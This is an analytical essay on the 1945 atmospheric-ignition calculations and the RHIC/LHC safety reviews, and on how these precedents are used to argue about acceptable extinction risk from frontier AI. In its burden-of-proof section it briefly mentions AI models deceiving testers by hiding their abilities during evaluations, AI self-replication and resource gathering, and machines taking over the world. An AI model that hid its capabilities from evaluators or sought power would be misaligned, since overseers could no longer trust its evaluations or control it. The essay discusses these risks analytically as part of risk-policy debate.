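# The atmospheric-ignition and particle-collider precedents in arguments about AI risk

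## The bomb test and the colliders: what was feared and how it was ruled out

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and before two large particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008, physicists examined whether the experiments could destroy the world. The bomb's designers asked whether its heat could set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air, and the collider physicists asked whether a collision could create something that would consume the planet. People arguing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now cite both cases, often to compare the tiny probabilities that physicists discussed with the 10% or 20% that some AI executives and researchers give for a catastrophe.

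### Atmospheric ignition

In 1942, a handful of theorists met at Berkeley, California, to work on the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already interested in a further weapon, in which a fission bomb (one that splits heavy nuclei) would heat a vessel of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. He asked whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the air around it. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, later head of the theory division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory, went to tell Arthur Compton, who was then in charge of the work. Meanwhile, Bethe studied the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled that Teller was quickly persuaded.

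Bethe may have remembered the question as somewhat more settled than it was. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that Compton and Oppenheimer left their talk thinking that more experiments were needed.

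The physics is not hard to follow in outline. In fusion, two light nuclei merge, or swap parts, and release energy. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so only a violent collision brings them close enough for the nuclear force to act, and collisions grow more violent as a gas gets hotter. A deuterium nucleus carries one unit of charge and a nitrogen nucleus seven, which makes the repulsion between two nitrogen nuclei 49 times as strong at the same distance. (Nothing burns in the everyday sense. "Ignition" is a figure of speech, and the oxygen in the air has no special role.)

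A few fusions near the bomb would do no harm. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to release energy faster than it loses it, or the region cools before it can heat the next one. In very hot air, the main loss is radiation. The heat strips electrons from their nuclei, and whenever a loose electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is largely transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

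### The calculation in LA-602

The fullest account of that comparison is LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, so nobody can have relied on it when deciding to set off the bomb. Historians know the wartime calculations only indirectly. Bethe told Horgan that Teller had given the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. There are also references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. LA-602 probably follows the same reasoning as that earlier work, though we can only guess how closely.

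Because they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They identified collisions between pairs of nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous reaction, since oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei and would yield comparatively little energy. One of the most energetic outcomes of such a collision produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). They assumed every reaction released that much. The two nuclei could also fuse into a single silicon nucleus, but this happens rarely, and the energy would leave as gamma rays, which would not keep the air hot.

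Next they needed the chance that two nitrogen nuclei react when they meet, which physicists express as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The three used the geometric area of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters), which assumes that every pair of nuclei that touch will react. In one version of the calculation they kept this value at all energies, ignoring the electrical repulsion between nuclei. In another they used it only for collisions energetic enough to overcome the repulsion, and at lower energies allowed for the small chance of quantum tunneling through it.

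The rate of energy gain per nitrogen nucleus then follows:

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section times the relative speed of two nuclei, averaged over the range of speeds in a gas at the given temperature. The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With the constant cross section, the gain comes to about 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. (Nuclear physicists often state temperatures as energies; 1 MeV corresponds to roughly 12 billion degrees.)

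They also checked for reactions that might add to this. Protons can react with nitrogen, and although ordinary air contains little hydrogen, a bomb might add more by raising clouds of steam over an ocean. The protons, neutrons and alpha particles released by nitrogen fusion might also hit more nitrogen. In each case the cross sections looked too small to matter much. The measured peaks for neutrons were only about an eighth of a barn, compared with the 2 barns they had already assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen.

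Calculating the rate of energy loss required more care, because electrons radiate the energy and fusion does not heat them immediately. Nuclei share energy quickly with each other but more slowly with the much lighter electrons, so the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less than they would at the same temperature. To find the loss rate at each nuclear temperature, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the electron temperature at which electrons gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they lose it as X-rays.

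They called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". At low temperatures it is enormous, because repulsion keeps nearly all the nuclei too far apart to fuse. It falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. So even at the worst temperature, and with fusion exaggerated, the air would lose 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained, and would cool. The safety factor is a ratio of energy rates, not a probability, so 1.6 does not mean that the world came within a factor of two of ending.

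LA-602 addresses the objection that a large enough ball of hot air would trap its own X-rays. At such temperatures, the radiation itself would have to hold a huge amount of energy in every cubic meter, and nitrogen fusion falls short of supplying it by many orders of magnitude.

A bomb also falls far short of heating the air to 10 MeV. That is over 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million, according to Wiescher and Langanke. Heating a small pocket would not be enough either, because the alpha particles from nitrogen fusion travel some distance before they give up their energy, and they leave a hot region smaller than that distance. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the minimum at a sphere 57 meters in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all of the energy went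 into the air, and they thought that at most 1% would. Complete fission of one kilogram releases roughly the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT, which was about the yield of the Trinity bomb, so Trinity was too small by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

A thermonuclear bomb worried them more, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. Even so, they calculated that the bomb itself, not the heated air, would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. In a fireball of the size such a bomb would produce, X-rays crossing the hot gas would also collide with fast electrons and take energy from them, a process known as inverse Compton scattering. This loss would quench the reaction within a few hundred meters. Wiescher and Langanke read the report's abstract as leaving the danger open for much larger bombs, but according to the rest of the abstract, this extra loss makes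 a chain reaction impossible in that case too.

The last paragraphs of Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report are surprisingly cautious. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points to the "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than the one analyzed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to propagate, and that unlimited propagation was less likely still, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". They did not give a numerical probability. The often-quoted "three in a million" comes from a 1959 magazine interview with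 Compton.

Those closing sentences seem to give little reason to doubt the rest. They say the model might be incomplete, which is true of any model, but describe no flaw in the energy balance. Kent, who harshly criticizes other risk assessments, finds the physical arguments convincing.

### Later work on the air and the oceans

Oak Ridge National Laboratory later did the missing experiments. According to Wiescher and Langanke, it built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure, among other things, the fusion of nitrogen with nitrogen and of oxygen with oxygen. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data were wanted. The measured cross section was smaller than the geometric value in LA-602, so the real margin was wider than 1.6.

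Bethe had meanwhile offered a simpler argument against ignition, which doesn't need most of the calculations in LA-602. Protons react with carbon and nitrogen very slowly in stars, even though conditions there are far more favorable than any in air or water. In an article republished in 2020, Bethe estimated that the carbon in the Sun would last several million years if nothing replenished it. That reaction is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow to cause an explosion.

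The question persisted as bombs grew about 2,500-fold between Trinity and the largest hydrogen bomb, and some tests took place under water. In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear of atmospheric ignition in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of it. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, then took a more general approach in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979). They worked out what conditions a nuclear detonation must meet to travel any distance through a layer of gas or liquid, both when matter and radiation are at about the same temperature and when the matter is much hotter. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans can sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances".

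They also calculated that an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if the water contained twenty times as much deuterium as it does. The largest bomb ever detonated, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, had a yield of 50 megatons.

### Three fears about colliders

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and makes them collide. Speculation about possible disasters reached the public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides heavy nuclei such as those of gold. Kent calls the concern "rather unfocussed", but it led two groups of physicists (Busza and colleagues, and Dar and colleagues) to publish detailed safety reviews. Much the same questions then came up about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory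 near Geneva. CERN commissioned its own reviews, which appeared in 2003 and 2008.

Critics of the colliders feared that a collision would create a tiny object that would keep growing by itself, not that it would release too much heat. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compare the energy released when two protons collide at the LHC to that of two mosquitoes colliding. But the protons' energy is concentrated in a space far smaller than an atom, where it can create particles that ordinary matter does not contain.

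The main fear about RHIC was that it would make a strangelet that could seed a runaway reaction. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists have speculated that a strangelet, a lump with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks, might be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. Kent lists five conditions for a disaster: stable strange matter exists, negatively charged strangelets are long-lived, the collider can make them, one of them survives being slowed down in the surrounding matter, and it then fuses with nucleus after nucleus until it has converted the Earth. The charge matters because nuclei are positive, so they would attract a negative strangelet but repel a positive one. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing, but grants that the last two would be plausible if those three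 held.

Theoretical calculations suggest that very small strangelets fall apart at once, and that stable ones, if there are any, would most likely be positively charged. Ellis and colleagues concede that no rigorous proof excludes a long-lived negative one. Heavy-ion collisions are also unlikely to produce strangelets because they are so hot. A few MeV is enough to break up a strangelet, and measurements at RHIC fit a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees, so Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of producing one to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. They expected LHC collisions to be at least as hot and to have a lower density of protons and neutrons, making strangelets less likely there than at RHIC.

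Microscopic black holes became the main worry about the LHC. Under Einstein's general relativity, the machine cannot make them because gravity between single particles is far too weak. But in some speculative theories, extra dimensions make gravity strong at very short distances, and the LHC might just produce a black hole. It should then vanish almost immediately. Stephen Hawking argued in the 1970s that black holes lose energy by radiating particles. Physicists broadly accept this, although no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the radiation directly. Even without Hawking's argument, quantum mechanics implies that if two quarks can combine to form a black hole, it can turn back into quarks very quickly, so a black hole could be dangerous only if both arguments failed.

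The third scenario would be the worst. What physicists call the vacuum, the state of empty space, may not be the lowest-energy state available. It might resemble a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside, which stays put unless something kicks it over the rim. If a collision gave the kick, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would form and expand, destroying the Earth and eventually perhaps the entire universe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had examined this possibility years before RHIC. (The CERN reviews also covered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that in some theories could make protons decay.)

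### The cosmic-ray argument

The theoretical arguments assume that the theories are roughly right, which is a weakness when the worry is about unknown physics. The cosmic-ray argument relies less on theory. Cosmic rays are particles, mostly protons and other nuclei, that arrive from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. If collisions at LHC energies could destroy planets or stars, cosmic rays would have been destroying them for billions of years.

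Each LHC proton was designed to carry 7 trillion electron volts (7 TeV), so a head-on collision makes 14 TeV available. A cosmic-ray proton strikes a stationary target, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match the LHC, it needs about 10¹⁷ electron volts (the square of 14 TeV divided by twice the rest energy of a proton). The most energetic cosmic rays observed reach about 10²⁰ electron volts.

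About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays above the threshold hit each square centimeter of the Earth every second. Ellis and colleagues multiply this rate by the Earth's surface area, 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters, and its age, 4.5 billion years, and get more than 3 × 10²² collisions. Each of the two main LHC detectors was to record about 10¹⁷ over its planned lifetime, so the Earth has undergone the equivalent of some hundred thousand complete LHC programs. The Sun, with ten thousand times the surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programs, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹.

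This argument is close to decisive for vacuum decay. A bubble would expand no matter how fast the debris around it was moving, and one that formed long ago anywhere in our part of the cosmos would have spread through a large part of the visible universe by now.

The Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions, but this may be weak evidence that strangelets or black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. A cosmic-ray collision throws its products forward at close to the speed of light, so a black hole made in one might pass straight through the Earth. The two beams at the LHC have equal and opposite momentum, so a heavy new object might come out slowly enough to stay in the Earth.

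Most black holes made from quarks would carry an electric charge, and physicists understand well how matter slows charged objects. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of these black holes. This argument doesn't cover a black hole that is stable, electrically neutral and still able to swallow matter, but Ellis and colleagues know of no consistent theory that contains one.

They considered it anyway, using evidence from dead stars. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remnants of ordinary stars, are so dense that even a fast, neutral black hole would come to a stop inside one. It would then grow quickly by consuming the matter around it and destroy the star, releasing enough energy in the final stages to be highly visible. Astronomers see plenty of white dwarfs and neutron stars that are far older than the time this would take.

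How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the number of dimensions. If only five or six dimensions of space-time matter at LHC energies, gravity is strong enough that the effect on dense stars would be observable. With seven or more, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that it would not harm the planet for billions of years. Both branches of the argument rely on calculated growth rates, though the calculations assumed the worst case each time.

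The RHIC reviewers argued separately against the danger from strangelets, using the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting iron in the lunar surface for billions of years without turning the Moon into strange matter. The argument assumed that iron colliding with iron resembles gold colliding with gold, and that at least some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive, since a fast one might break up in the lunar rock. By 2008 RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the results supported both assumptions. These results were useful for assessing the LHC, but they could not have informed the decision about whether to run RHIC because they came from running it.

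Dar and colleagues avoided the assumption about speed by considering cosmic-ray nuclei that collide with one another in interstellar space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would end up in stars as the stars formed. If the strangelets then converted the matter around them, stars would explode far more often than astronomers observe. This argument assumes instead that the strangelets last long enough to be caught up in a star.

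### What the CERN reviews concluded

The 2003 review found "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC". Ellis and colleagues revisited it in 2008, using new RHIC data and a detailed study of black-hole growth. They confirmed its conclusion and judged the case stronger than before. They argued that stable neutral black holes contradict every known theoretical framework, and that even if those frameworks are wrong, either the survival of dense stars rules such black holes out or they would grow too slowly to do any damage within the lifetime of the solar system. CERN's reviewers stated these conclusions in words and did not express them as a probability.

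The RHIC reviewers did publish numbers. Reading them, or the AI percentages that people compare with them, requires three terms. An upper bound is a value that a probability does not exceed, given certain assumptions, rather than an estimate of the probability itself. Kent explains that if the risk were larger than the bound, we would expect to see something that we do not see, such as a missing Moon; the true risk may be far smaller, or zero. A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something, whether or not any calculation supports it. Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Kent multiplies the main bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 in 100 million, by a world population of 6 billion and gets a ceiling of 120 expected deaths. This figure is an average over two possible outcomes, a very likely one in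 which strangelets kill nobody and a very unlikely one in which they kill everybody.

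## The argument that the precedents condemn frontier AI development

Some of the people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, think it might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The same week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

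Physicists worried about the end of the world had talked about chances of a few in a million, or less. One can turn the contrast into an argument against developing frontier AI:

1. Physicists who asked whether an experiment might destroy the world treated a chance of a few in a million as the most they could accept.
2. The people building frontier AI put the chance of a comparable catastrophe thousands of times higher.
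3. No relevant difference between the cases makes the larger risk acceptable.
4. Therefore, developers should stop until someone has shown that the risk is small.

The "few in a million" figure comes from Arthur Compton. In AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (2023), Harlan Stewart quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, and said that ignition was "simply impossible". But the argument depends only on Compton's limit, which he could have set whether or not anybody calculated a probability.

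### How large the gap is

A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. The gap looks larger when measured in expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths, while 10% of today's 8 billion people is 800 million, more than 100,000 times as many. But the extra factor of three and a half comes from population growth, which isn't a reason to judge AI more harshly.

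The AI estimates could be far too high and the risk would still exceed Compton's limit. If Hubinger and Hinton exaggerate the danger a thousandfold, the true chance is 1 in 10,000, which is 33 times that limit.

The two numbers cover different lengths of time, since Compton was thinking about a single bomb and Hubinger about ten years of work by many companies. This doesn't help the developers much. If we spread a 10% risk evenly over a decade, it uses up Compton's three in a million about every two and a half hours. (The real risk presumably isn't spread evenly, because the danger is supposed to grow with the abilities of the systems.)

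The collider figures are harder to use in this way. Stewart reports that Busza and colleagues derived bounds for RHIC ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions. Dividing 10% by these bounds gives results from 10,000 to 5 billion. None of these results is a comparison of the two risks, because the bounds are not estimates.

### Whether physicists had a limit

Stewart's essay was an early attempt to make the comparison systematically. It covers five cases in which scientists considered whether their research might end the world, and looks for the largest risk anyone was prepared to accept in each. For the bomb, Stewart uses Compton's figure of three in a million, roughly the chance of dying in one skydive. For RHIC, the figure is the 2 in 100 million that Dar and colleagues called "a safe and stringent upper bound". For AI, Stewart found few attempts to set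 a limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested that his own limit might be as high as 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. All three figures are below the 5% to 10% chance that the median researcher in a survey gave to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The historical half of this comparison is thinner than it looks. Dar and colleagues called their bound safe, but this doesn't tell us where they would have drawn the line, and they might have been just as happy with a bound ten times higher. Busza and colleagues wrote in a first version of their review that their bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase from the final version, and stated instead that they were not attempting to decide what upper limit was acceptable. For the bomb, Stewart found no documented limit except Compton's. So the claim about what physicists would accept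 comes down to one physicist, whose limit we know from one magazine article. (Stewart points out that Compton lived for another three years and never disputed it.)

The argument does not depend on Compton. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, reaches the same conclusion from nuclear reactors. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if we accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown each year, we should accept a chance of extinction no higher than one in 100 million to one in a billion. By this standard, he says, AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

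Those factors seem to assume an AI risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If the risk were 10% in a single decade, the factors would be ten times larger. Russell has also used different starting points. The New World reports him using a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, not one in ten million. In sworn testimony in December 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, he argued from asteroids instead. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk from AI should be no worse than such background risks, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. The assumed AI risk is so far above the acceptable level that a factor of ten in the standard makes no practical difference.

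Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. He does not rely on Compton's limit to reach this view. A 1% chance is 3,300 times that limit, so someone could reject it and still accept far more risk than Compton would.

The bomb project adds an example of someone setting a limit when keeping it might have had grave consequences. A reactor safety standard defines the risk that the public will accept from a company. Compton was helping to run the project, feared that Germany might get the bomb first, and still told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Stewart emphasizes this. AI executives who say that they can't risk stopping are claiming to be under more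 pressure than Compton was.

### Too large a risk, or a risk nobody has calculated

People who cite the precedents often complain both that the risk from AI is too large and that nobody has calculated it. Russell made both complaints in the same testimony. When asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction, he said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He attributed a 25% estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu and described it as a best guess based on everything Acemoglu understood about the technology and its regulation. He then said that nothing the experts and chief executives were saying suggested a risk anywhere near as low as 1 in 100 million.

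These complaints are in tension. If no one knows how to calculate the risk, then 10% is a guess, and dividing it by Compton's limit gives a ratio that looks more precise than it is. The remedies also differ. Someone who believes the risk is 10% wants the companies to stop or to make their systems much safer, while someone who objects to the missing calculation wants them to calculate the risk and might let them continue if it is small enough.

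According to PC Gamer, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students want developers to calculate the chance of losing control of a very advanced AI before releasing it, as Compton did for atmospheric ignition before the Trinity test. Jason Matheny drew a similar lesson from a conflicting account of the history while he was director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a comment published by the center, he wrote that physicists did not show why ignition was impossible until after the test, and that for new technologies such as AI in missile warning "we should do better".

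Matheny is wrong about the date, because Bethe and Konopinski had worked on the problem before the Trinity test. The mistake is easy to make, since the only detailed calculation most people can read, LA-602, dates from 1946. Matheny also repeats a story that Enrico Fermi thought the chance of ignition might be as high as 10%, which would make Trinity about as risky as AI. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* gives a milder version, in which Fermi mischievously offered bets on whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. It adds that Bethe had already found such a fire almost certainly impossible.

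Tegmark thus treats the test as a model of diligence, while Matheny treats it as a warning about negligence. Only Tegmark's reading supports the argument from Compton's limit. If the bomb's designers were reckless, it makes little sense to hold AI companies to their standards, although one could still say that the companies are repeating their mistake with worse odds.

### The burden of proof

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström joins the two complaints by asking who bears the burden of proof. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) begins by imagining you in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You refuse, of course. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then about to decide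 whether to release GPT-5.

Häggström lists the differences between the two cases. There are no reliable odds for the release of an AI model. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but the number of lives at stake is eight billion instead of four. The driver at least asks the passengers. He thinks these differences together make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

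The difference in stakes does not obviously make the duty stronger. Refusal is easy in the example because the driver gains almost nothing by jumping, and a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital might reasonably jump. Gilbert + Tobin describe a fairer version from Bengio, in which you are driving your family up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with steep drops, no guardrails and perhaps an incredible prize at the top. As with AI, the benefit may be large and nobody knows the odds. Most people would still slow down, though fewer would turn back.

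Häggström mainly argues that developers must show that a system's risk is small before they release it. He judges the current risk to be in double-digit percentages but accepts that others may dispute this, and he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of deaths. He objects that the companies' safety tests, known as evals, cannot show that the risk is small. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that can deceive its testers might hide its abilities. Testers also have to run the model inside the company before they know whether doing so is safe.

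He adds that a limit on the risk from one release is a poor guide to the total risk from many. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of ending the world, human extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. At Compton's limit of three in a million per bomb, it would take about 230,000 bombs to reach even odds.

Häggström argues that people have taken this kind of gamble before. He compares the last sentence of LA-602, which calls further work "highly desirable", with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that GPT-4 "is probably not yet capable of" this but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds the wording eerily similar and writes that in both cases the people in charge went ahead anyway.

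Häggström presents LA-602 as the report that the Manhattan Project had in hand when it went ahead with Trinity, but it dates from a year after the test. The wartime calculations may have ended with the same caveat, or with none. A call for further research is also weak evidence of recklessness, since a great many scientific papers end with one. The evidence that precedes the caveat matters more. In LA-602, the caveat follows a calculation that exaggerated the danger at every doubtful point and still found that the air would cool. OpenAI had no comparable theory of what a model can do and relied on tests of the model itself. This difference strengthens Häggström's case against the AI companies, although it makes the two situations less alike.

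Putting the burden of proof on developers also reconciles the two complaints. If the 10% estimates are roughly right, the risk is far too large, and if they are baseless, nobody has shown that it is small. Either way, developers have not shown that they should be allowed to continue.

Nobody can prove that a new technology is harmless, so a rule that always demanded proof would forbid nearly everything. Before demanding proof, one needs some reason to take a particular disaster seriously. Teller gave such a reason for the bomb when he named a reaction that might spread. Häggström gives a more general one for AI, which is that machines could, perhaps soon, far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, and that their goals may conflict with ours unless people solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match human values). Anyone who finds this as far-fetched as a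 strangelet destroying the Earth will not think the developers owe them a proof.

### Whether anything justifies the larger risk

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that no relevant difference makes the larger risk acceptable. Compton's limit could be replaced with another, and the AI estimates could be a thousand times too high, without undermining the argument. But a big enough benefit, or a big enough danger in stopping, might justify a risk that would be absurd for a physics experiment. RHIC and the LHC offered knowledge, and nobody thought that humanity would die out without them.

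The philosopher Derek Leben thinks this difference overturns the argument. His *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) starts from a lawsuit in which the chemist Otto Rössler claimed that the LHC might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely but did not say it was impossible. Leben asks how likely such a disaster must be before it outweighs the benefits of an experiment.

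His answer borrows from Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of an infinite reward or punishment outweighs every finite one. Leben adds that a disaster must first be plausible, and he suggests that an AI catastrophe might meet this condition while the LHC black hole may not. The resulting argument against AI does not need a ratio. It holds that the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss and that AI has a plausible chance of causing it, so no finite benefit is worth the risk. Leben finds each premise extremely credible.

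Leben then rejects the conclusion. Humanity might also go extinct because it did not build an AI clever enough to save it from other threats. If that is also plausible, both building AI and not building it risk an infinite loss. Leben says that these losses cancel out, leaving only the finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favor building AI.

The cancellation fails because infinity minus infinity is undefined, not zero. Treating the two options as equal would also mean that a 90% chance of extinction is no worse than a 1% chance. The natural fix is to choose whichever option makes extinction less likely. Building AI would then be right only if going without it were at least as dangerous, and Leben offers no estimate of that danger beyond saying he personally finds it plausible.

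He also compares building AI with never building it, but the argument from the precedents is that developers should wait until the risk is small. His example of a threat that AI might solve, taken from an Isaac Asimov story, is the heat death of the universe, which is not urgent, though a pandemic or a nuclear war might be. To justify a 10% risk now, a defender of AI would have to show that waiting, perhaps for a few decades, adds a comparable risk of extinction from other causes, which is much harder than showing that humanity will need AI eventually.

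### Who would have to stop

The other commonly raised difference is competition. According to Fortune (2026), Russell says the chief executives of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Häggström accepts that such pressures help explain what the companies do, but says they do not automatically excuse it.

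A company that stops by itself removes only its own share of the danger. But that share would be below Compton's limit only if the company accounted for less than 1/33,000 of a total risk of 10%, which is hard to believe of any leading developer. The company could still argue that its presence makes the race safer, so that stopping would raise the risk. Governments acting together could not use this defense, because they could halt everyone at once. Bengio makes the related point in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could apply the precautionary principle together and would not strictly need to know how to control a very powerful AI.

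Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, uses atmospheric ignition to make a point about competition between countries. Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, and akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the signatories' comments under the same title. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project had feared igniting the oxygen in the atmosphere and gone ahead with the test, and worried that an arms race with China would lead people to take "terribly excessive safety risks". The feared reaction involved nitrogen, and physicists had studied it before the test. The worry about arms races doesn't depend on either detail, but the precedent supports it less than Zhao suggests, because Compton, by his own account, was prepared to stop despite being in an arms race.

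According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to stop development. Russell wants governments to go further and set acceptable levels of risk for each kind of harm, NDTV reports.

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, comes closer to the argument's conclusion. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. The letter gives no acceptable probability, and the ban would still allow frontier systems that fall short of superintelligence. The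 LHC would easily have met the condition of scientific agreement, but Trinity could not have met the condition of public support because the public did not know the bomb existed.

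## The argument that the precedents permit going ahead

One can also read the same history as permission to go ahead. Nobody proved that the chance of disaster was zero, but the physicists proceeded and no disaster followed. A frontier AI developer could ask why the rules should be stricter for AI, and add that stopping would only leave the technology to somebody worse.

Critics attribute this argument to AI developers more often than developers state it. US officials who call for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, mostly want to copy its speed and success. The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao brought up the ignition scare in July 2026 as a warning. Anyone who wants the strongest version of the argument has to piece it together. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, supplies some of the pieces. He searched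 Richard Rhodes' history of the bomb for the reasons scientists had for building something so dangerous, and found several that resemble what AI developers say now.

### Going ahead without proof

Scientists can rarely prove that something new is perfectly safe. Kent, a severe critic of the RHIC reviews, accepts that it may be "very hard, if not impossible" to find arguments that justify enough confidence. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that the reaction might spread in some way they had not analyzed, and CERN's reviewers could not rigorously exclude a long-lived negative strangelet. Few people now think that either group behaved irresponsibly. If they didn't need proof, AI developers don't need it either, and the only remaining question is how much doubt is acceptable.

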